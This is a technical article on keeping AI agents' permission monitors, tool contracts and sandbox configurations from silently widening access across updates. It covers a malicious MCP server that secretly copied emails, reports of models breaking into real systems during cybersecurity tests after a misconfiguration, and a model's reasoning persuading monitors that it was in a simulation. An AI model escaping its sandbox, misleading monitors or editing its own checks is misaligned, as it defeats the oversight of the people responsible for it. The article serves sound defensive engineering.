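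For forbidden operations, the repeated comparisons give only totals. In one run, a similar change cut the number of forbidden operations that got through from 14 to three, but we can't tell whether all three were among the original 14. A team checking for widening should therefore match forbidden requests individually too. Jing and colleagues recommend accepting a change only if the new monitor blocks a chosen set of forbidden operations, always returns a usable decision, and still allows a list of lawful requests fixed in advance.

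### Blocking when either version blocks

A team can guarantee that switching to any new monitor won't allow actions the old one would block by keeping the old one running and blocking an action if either version blocks it. In our example, the pair blocks 1,894 of the 2,000 actions, including all six that the old monitor blocks but the new one would have allowed.

Adding a second monitor also blocks more legitimate work. When Jing and colleagues combined Qwen3.5-27B with OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, the pair avoided the one wrong approval but refused 171 more of the 767 lawful requests. With that mix of requests, the second monitor is worth having only if a wrong approval does more than 171 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. That may be true of leaking a customer database, but it is hardly true of a file edit that git can undo.

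The old monitor must also keep its old prompt and inputs, and the system has to treat its time-outs as blocks. Each action now needs two model calls. Xu and Wu point out that vendors retire old models on a schedule, so a team that rents its monitor can't keep it indefinitely. Running both monitors also preserves the old one's wrong blocks, which may have been the reason for the update. Once the team drops the old version to fix them, any remaining flips from block to allow take effect.

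Adding a second monitor widens access if it can clear actions that the first one flagged. In auto mode, an action proceeds if either the fast filter or the slower stage allows it. Anthropic reports that adding the slower stage reduced wrong blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary actions, while misses on the 52 real overeager actions rose from 6.6% to 17%.

### Fixed rules beneath the model

Deny rules enforced by ordinary code limit the damage from a bad model update. If the engine refuses writes to `/work/.git/` regardless of the model's output, no new model can allow them. A solver can still check edits to that rule.

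Auto mode also has "hard deny" rules against actions such as sending secrets outside the company. Anthropic says the classifier is designed never to approve these actions, so the rules still depend on a model's judgement and an update could weaken them. A rule in code is firmer, but it can't decide whether "clean up the PR" gave the agent permission to overwrite a project's history. Most of the classifier's misses involved such questions.

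### Reviewing every flip

A team can also replay recorded actions through the old and new monitors and have a person read every disagreement, starting with the newly allowed actions, of which our example has six. In live traffic, nobody has labeled the harmful actions in advance. If the monitors disagree on 1% of 100,000 actions a day, and half of those are newly allowed, someone has to read 500 newly allowed actions. People tire of such work. In Anthropic's experiment, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

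Software can't yet identify the flips reliably enough to replace the reviewers. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested signals such as the new model's confidence and how far its probabilities had moved from the old model's. The best signal varied with the task and the update. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. In one of the better cases this caught 40% of the negative flips, but using the old model also loses some answers that only the new one gets right.

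Once a reviewer confirms a flip, the team can add a deny rule or lower the threshold until the new monitor blocks that action. Neither change makes the monitor itself more permissive. Rewording the prompt or retraining the model may fix the flip but create others, so the team would have to repeat the whole comparison.

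## Tools, configuration and deployment: what a comparison of code does not see

An agent may be able to do more after an update even if a solver proves that the old and new versions of its permission engine make the same decision on every request. The proof shows only that the new version allows no new requests. The argument that the agent's authority hasn't grown also assumes that a request describes its effect, that every action passes through the engine, and that the version checked is the one running. Any of these assumptions can fail even if the proof is correct.

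### Tools that start doing something else

Many agents get their tools from programs, called servers, that other people write and update. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for this. For each tool, an MCP server supplies a name, a description and a schema that lists the arguments the tool accepts.

In September 2025, an email server named postmark-mcp began sending hidden copies of its users' emails to an outsider. The server impersonated the email company Postmark, which says the server's developer built trust over 15 versions and added the copying in version 1.0.16. According to The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party*, the change took one line of code, and people were downloading the server about 1,500 times a week.

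Suppose an agent used this server under a rule allowing it to email customers. The engine would have received the same requests before and after the update and allowed the same ones. Comparing policies or engines could not have revealed the copying, because neither had changed.

Tools on remote servers can also change without a new version number. *ProbeID* (2026) describes a test that sends fixed calls to tools and compares the replies with earlier ones. In ten repeats, three to eleven weeks after the first run, the same seven tools gave different replies, although every server's recorded version was unchanged. A different reply may be harmless, since a search tool should return new results. A tool that secretly copies an email can still return its usual reply, so a test that compares only replies could miss it.

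Tool updates are too common to treat each as an emergency. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that between the first and latest versions of MCP servers, developers modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%. The public registry of MCP servers doesn't show which tools changed. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined the registry's 72,606 version records, covering 21,643 servers, and found no tool definitions, because the record format has no place for them.

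### Effect contracts

Zhou and Zhang propose giving each tool an effect contract that explicitly describes the resources an operation may access, the data it may send, who may receive that data, and what it may change in other systems. Before a tool runs, the engine would compare the effects in its contract with the approved policy.

Contracts also make it possible to compare two versions of a tool. Let E(r) be the effects that the old contract lists for a request r, and E′(r) those in the new one. If the engine's own rules haven't widened, the remaining condition is:

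E′(r) ⊆ E(r) for every request r that the new version allows

Suppose the agent in our `/work` example writes files with a tool whose next version also keeps a backup online:

| `write(path, text)` | Old contract | New contract |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | The file at `path` | The file at `path` |
| Sends | Nothing | `text`, to a backup service |

The tool's name and arguments are the same, but the new version fails the condition because it sends data out. A person can then decide whether the agent's existing permission to write files should cover the backup.

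The check depends on accurate contracts. The engine may block legitimate work if a contract lists effects the tool can't have, and may miss unauthorized behavior if the contract omits an effect. A dishonest developer won't declare a hidden copy. Zhou and Zhang therefore suggest combining developers' descriptions with code analysis, trial runs in a sandbox and records of outgoing data, and repeating the comparison at each update. Some effects of services that outsiders can't inspect will remain uncertain, and the contract should mark them as such.

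The limits in a contract also have to reach whatever carries out the action. In Zhou and Zhang's example of the summary for Alice, the credential no longer contains the limits on content and recipient, so either the mail service has to receive and enforce them, or another program has to do so before the request reaches the service. Checking the final list of recipients would also have exposed the hidden copies from postmark-mcp.

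### Updates that widen a tool's arguments

Some changes appear in a tool's schema, where a program can find them. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer. Version 0.1.35 gave its command tool an optional argument that selects which shell interprets the command. Every old call still worked, so the update was backward compatible. But a rule that checks the text of commands may not have the same effect if it was written for one shell and the command runs in another.

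Under Ameur and colleagues' rule, the user must approve a tool again if its new schema lets the agent supply, or leave out, anything the old one didn't. Users can list arguments they consider harmless. The researchers applied the rule to 604 releases of 39 servers. Of 580 schema changes that kept every old call valid, 412 widened something. At least 76 of the 580 added or widened an argument that determines what the tool acts on, where data goes or how the action runs. The researchers also surveyed eight MCP clients and scanners and found none that asks for approval again when a schema widens, although they couldn't determine this for two.

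In one set of tests, a tool changed its behavior while its schema stayed the same, and none of the rules being compared detected the change. If a tool runs on the user's own machine, a team can record a hash of its code and block any other version until someone has reviewed it. A team can't do this for a remote service, so it is safer to limit what data the agent may send to it.

### Paths with no check

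An engine can only refuse requests that it receives. Suppose a developer gives our agent a new tool, `save_image`, that opens files directly instead of sending a request to the engine. The agent can now save an image outside `/work`, even though neither the `/work` rule nor the engine has changed.

Some popular software for building agents does not check whether a tool call is authorized unless a developer adds that check. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found this to be the default in LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, so a developer who adds a new tool may forget to add the check for it.

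Linux developers faced the same problem on a larger scale. The Linux Security Modules framework lets an administrator choose which access rules the kernel enforces. Developers inserted calls to these rules, known as hooks, by hand throughout the kernel, each before the operation it guards. *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* (Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang, 2002) describes tools that check the placement while the kernel runs. The tools found some errors, but only on code paths that the test programs used.

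The same researchers then turned to static analysis, which can follow paths that no test has run. Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, used a program that tracks labels on variables:

1. Label each file, network socket or other protected object "unchecked" where a function first obtains it.
2. Require the label "checked" in every function that receives such an object and reads or changes its contents.
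3. Change an object's label to "checked" after a hook has approved it.
4. Report every path on which an unchecked object reaches a function that requires a checked one.

A modified compiler and a set of scripts added most of the labels. An operation that needs several permissions can have a label for each. Deleting a file from a directory, for instance, requires three checks.

The analysis reported 524 errors in four parts of Linux 2.4.9, and most were false alarms. Many came from functions that only initialize an object or count how many programs are using it. Listing these functions as safe reduced the total to 126.

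One of the real errors was exploitable. When a program asked to lock a file, the kernel looked up the file once for the security check and again to apply the lock, so it could lock a different file from the one it had checked. Ordinary tests would probably have missed this, because in a well-behaved program both lookups find the same file. Zhang and colleagues published a patch, and later kernels included it.

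They also ran the analysis on Linux 2.4.18, with little manual work apart from identifying false alarms. It took about 40 minutes on a computer of the time, so developers could have repeated it for every release. But a clean result would not have been proof, because the analysis ignored global variables and some assignments. *Runtime Verification of Linux Kernel Security Module* (2020) summarizes a later method that checks, during the kernel build, that every path from a system call to a flow of information passes through at least one hook.

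An agent's runtime is much smaller than a kernel, and its developers can design it so that an ordinary compiler does this work:

```
approve(request)    returns an ApprovedWrite, or refuses
write_file(w)       accepts only an ApprovedWrite
```

If only the engine can create an `ApprovedWrite`, and only `write_file` can open files for writing, the new image tool won't compile until its developer sends the request through the engine. A script should also reject any other code in the runtime that opens files directly.

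### When something else is running

Even a correct engine that receives every request gives no protection if the machine runs different code. An older build may still be in use after the source code is fixed, or a merge may drop lines after the review, as happened to OpenSSH.

Settings can fail in the same way. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration connected supposedly isolated models to the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither the company nor its testing partner knew the connection was open.

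Comparing two versions of the sandbox's code would not have revealed this, but a test that tried to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox could have. The test could then have canceled the run if the attempt succeeded. Anthropic writes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. It now asks its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

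Old and new versions may also run side by side during an update. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) reports that when a call to create a repository gives only a name, version 1.4 of GitHub's MCP server makes the repository private, while version 1.3 makes it public. If a user approves the call under version 1.4 and an administrator rolls the server back to version 1.3 before the call runs, it creates a public repository.

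Kim and Kang propose recording, when the model writes a call, which version of the tool may carry it out. The record can also name one replacement version if its effects on that call are acceptable. They tested this on six calls that were pending during a version change. The method completed the three that would still create private repositories and blocked the three that would have created public ones. Requiring the original version blocked all six, and approving the whole new release let all six through.

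When the checks pass, a team can take a fingerprint of the engine's program, policy, settings and list of tools. The runtime recomputes the fingerprint at startup and stops if it differs. A fingerprint doesn't show whether the machine has every program the sandbox needs, so the runtime should also attempt a few forbidden actions, such as writing to `/workshop/test`, and start the agent only if they all fail.

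### A release procedure

A team can combine these checks into one procedure for every change to the policy, engine, tools or configuration. The person making the change first declares what kind it is, which determines the evidence it needs.

| Declared as | Evidence | The release stops if |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | A proof, or differential tests and golden traces | Any decision differs |
| Narrowing | A proof or tests showing that the old version allowed everything the new one allows | Anything is newly allowed |
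| Widening | An exact description of what should become possible, approved by someone other than the author | Anything outside the description is newly allowed |

A program then tests the declaration. If the developer who tidied the `/work` rule had declared the edit equivalent, the program would have returned `/workshop/a` and stopped the release.

Declaring a widening exactly solves a problem that came up with Linux's user namespaces, where an intended widening would have hidden an unintended one. Let W be the set of requests that the author wants to allow. The new version passes if:

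A(P′) ⊆ A(P) ∪ W

Suppose the agent needs to write documentation in `/work-docs/`, so W contains every write to a path that starts with `/work-docs/`. To allow this, the developer removes the trailing slash from the permitted prefix `/work/`. An ordinary comparison reports that the edit widens access, which the developer intended. With W in the formula, the solver excludes the intended paths and still returns `/workshop/a`, an unintended addition.

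Every witness goes to a person, who either sends the change back or approves a larger W. A solver could produce witnesses forever, so the program should group them by tool and folder and show an example from each group. The person also needs to see a few requests near the edges of W, since the description may be too broad.

Adding a tool always widens what an agent may do, and so does adding an effect to a tool's contract. Rolling back can widen it too, because returning to the version before a security fix restores the vulnerability. Nobody wants to wait for a review during an outage, so the team should compare the current version with the rollback version in advance.

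In the release process that AWS describes for CheckNoNewAccess, a failed check on a proposed change only produces a comment for reviewers. For oversight code, a failed check should instead block the merge until an authorized person approves the change.

### Who may edit the checker

If people can edit the program that checks their changes, one edit can widen the agent's access and make the check accept it. In AWS's example, the reference policy is in separate storage and the commands that run the check are in the release system's settings, so a change to the policy repository affects neither. The golden traces and the record of approvals should be kept separate in the same way. Neither the agent nor the person proposing a change should be able to edit any of these four.

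In Agenra, Shivakumar and colleagues similarly assume that the agent may ask to run tools but may not change the policy or issue approvals. Their software enforces this boundary inside a single Python process, so it does not isolate arbitrary Python code. An agent that writes and runs its own programs therefore needs a stronger boundary, such as a separate process under a different account.

The checker also needs tests. Ameur and colleagues compared an earlier version of their rule with exact answers and found that it had silently accepted 27 of 330 widening changes. They then corrected the rule. After each edit to the checker, a team can run it on known widening changes and confirm that it still reports all of them.

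An approval should come from somebody with the authority to give it. Zhou and Zhang distinguish sources that may inform a decision from those that may authorize more access. A note in the code that the security team wants a change may help a reviewer, but it isn't the team's approval.

### When an AI agent wrote the change

A solver gives the same answer whoever wrote the policy, but the policy's author often chooses other parts of the evidence, including the test requests, the expected decisions, the effect contracts and the description of any intended widening. An AI agent may choose these badly because it misunderstood the task or followed instructions planted in something it read. A different person or program should therefore supply them, or at least check them without relying on the agent's account.

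The agent's explanation can also mislead an AI reviewer. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning on three of its incidents, and the monitors missed one because the reasoning persuaded them that the model was in a simulation. An automated reviewer of oversight code should therefore judge the edit and its witnesses before it receives the author's explanation. It makes sense for human reviewers to follow the same order.

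An agent can reasonably propose a change to its own permissions, since it may be the first to run into a rule that blocks legitimate work. It should keep working under the old permissions until someone else approves and installs the new ones.

### The cost of false alarms

People who receive too many warnings start to dismiss them. Anthropic found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about its training environments as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

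The choice of rule makes a large difference to the number of warnings. Ameur and colleagues counted how often each rule would have asked users to approve an existing tool again across the releases they studied:

| When the rule asks | Requests for approval | Compatible widenings silently accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The schema or description changes | 2,004 | 0 |
| The schema changes | 1,197 | 0 |
| The schema widens, or the checker can't tell | 645 | 0 |
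| Old calls may stop working | 617 | 412 |

Checking for widening takes only slightly more of users' time than checking for compatibility, which misses all 412 widenings. But 645 questions is still a lot, and many of them concern harmless arguments. Marking these arguments as harmless reduces the number of questions, but a mistaken mark would let a real widening through.

A reason for dismissing a witness is most useful if it can be written as a condition in the solver's formula, like the condition that excluded `/work` itself. But exceptions can go out of date. Zhang and colleagues note that for each new kernel release, somebody has to confirm that the functions on their safe list still do only what they did before.
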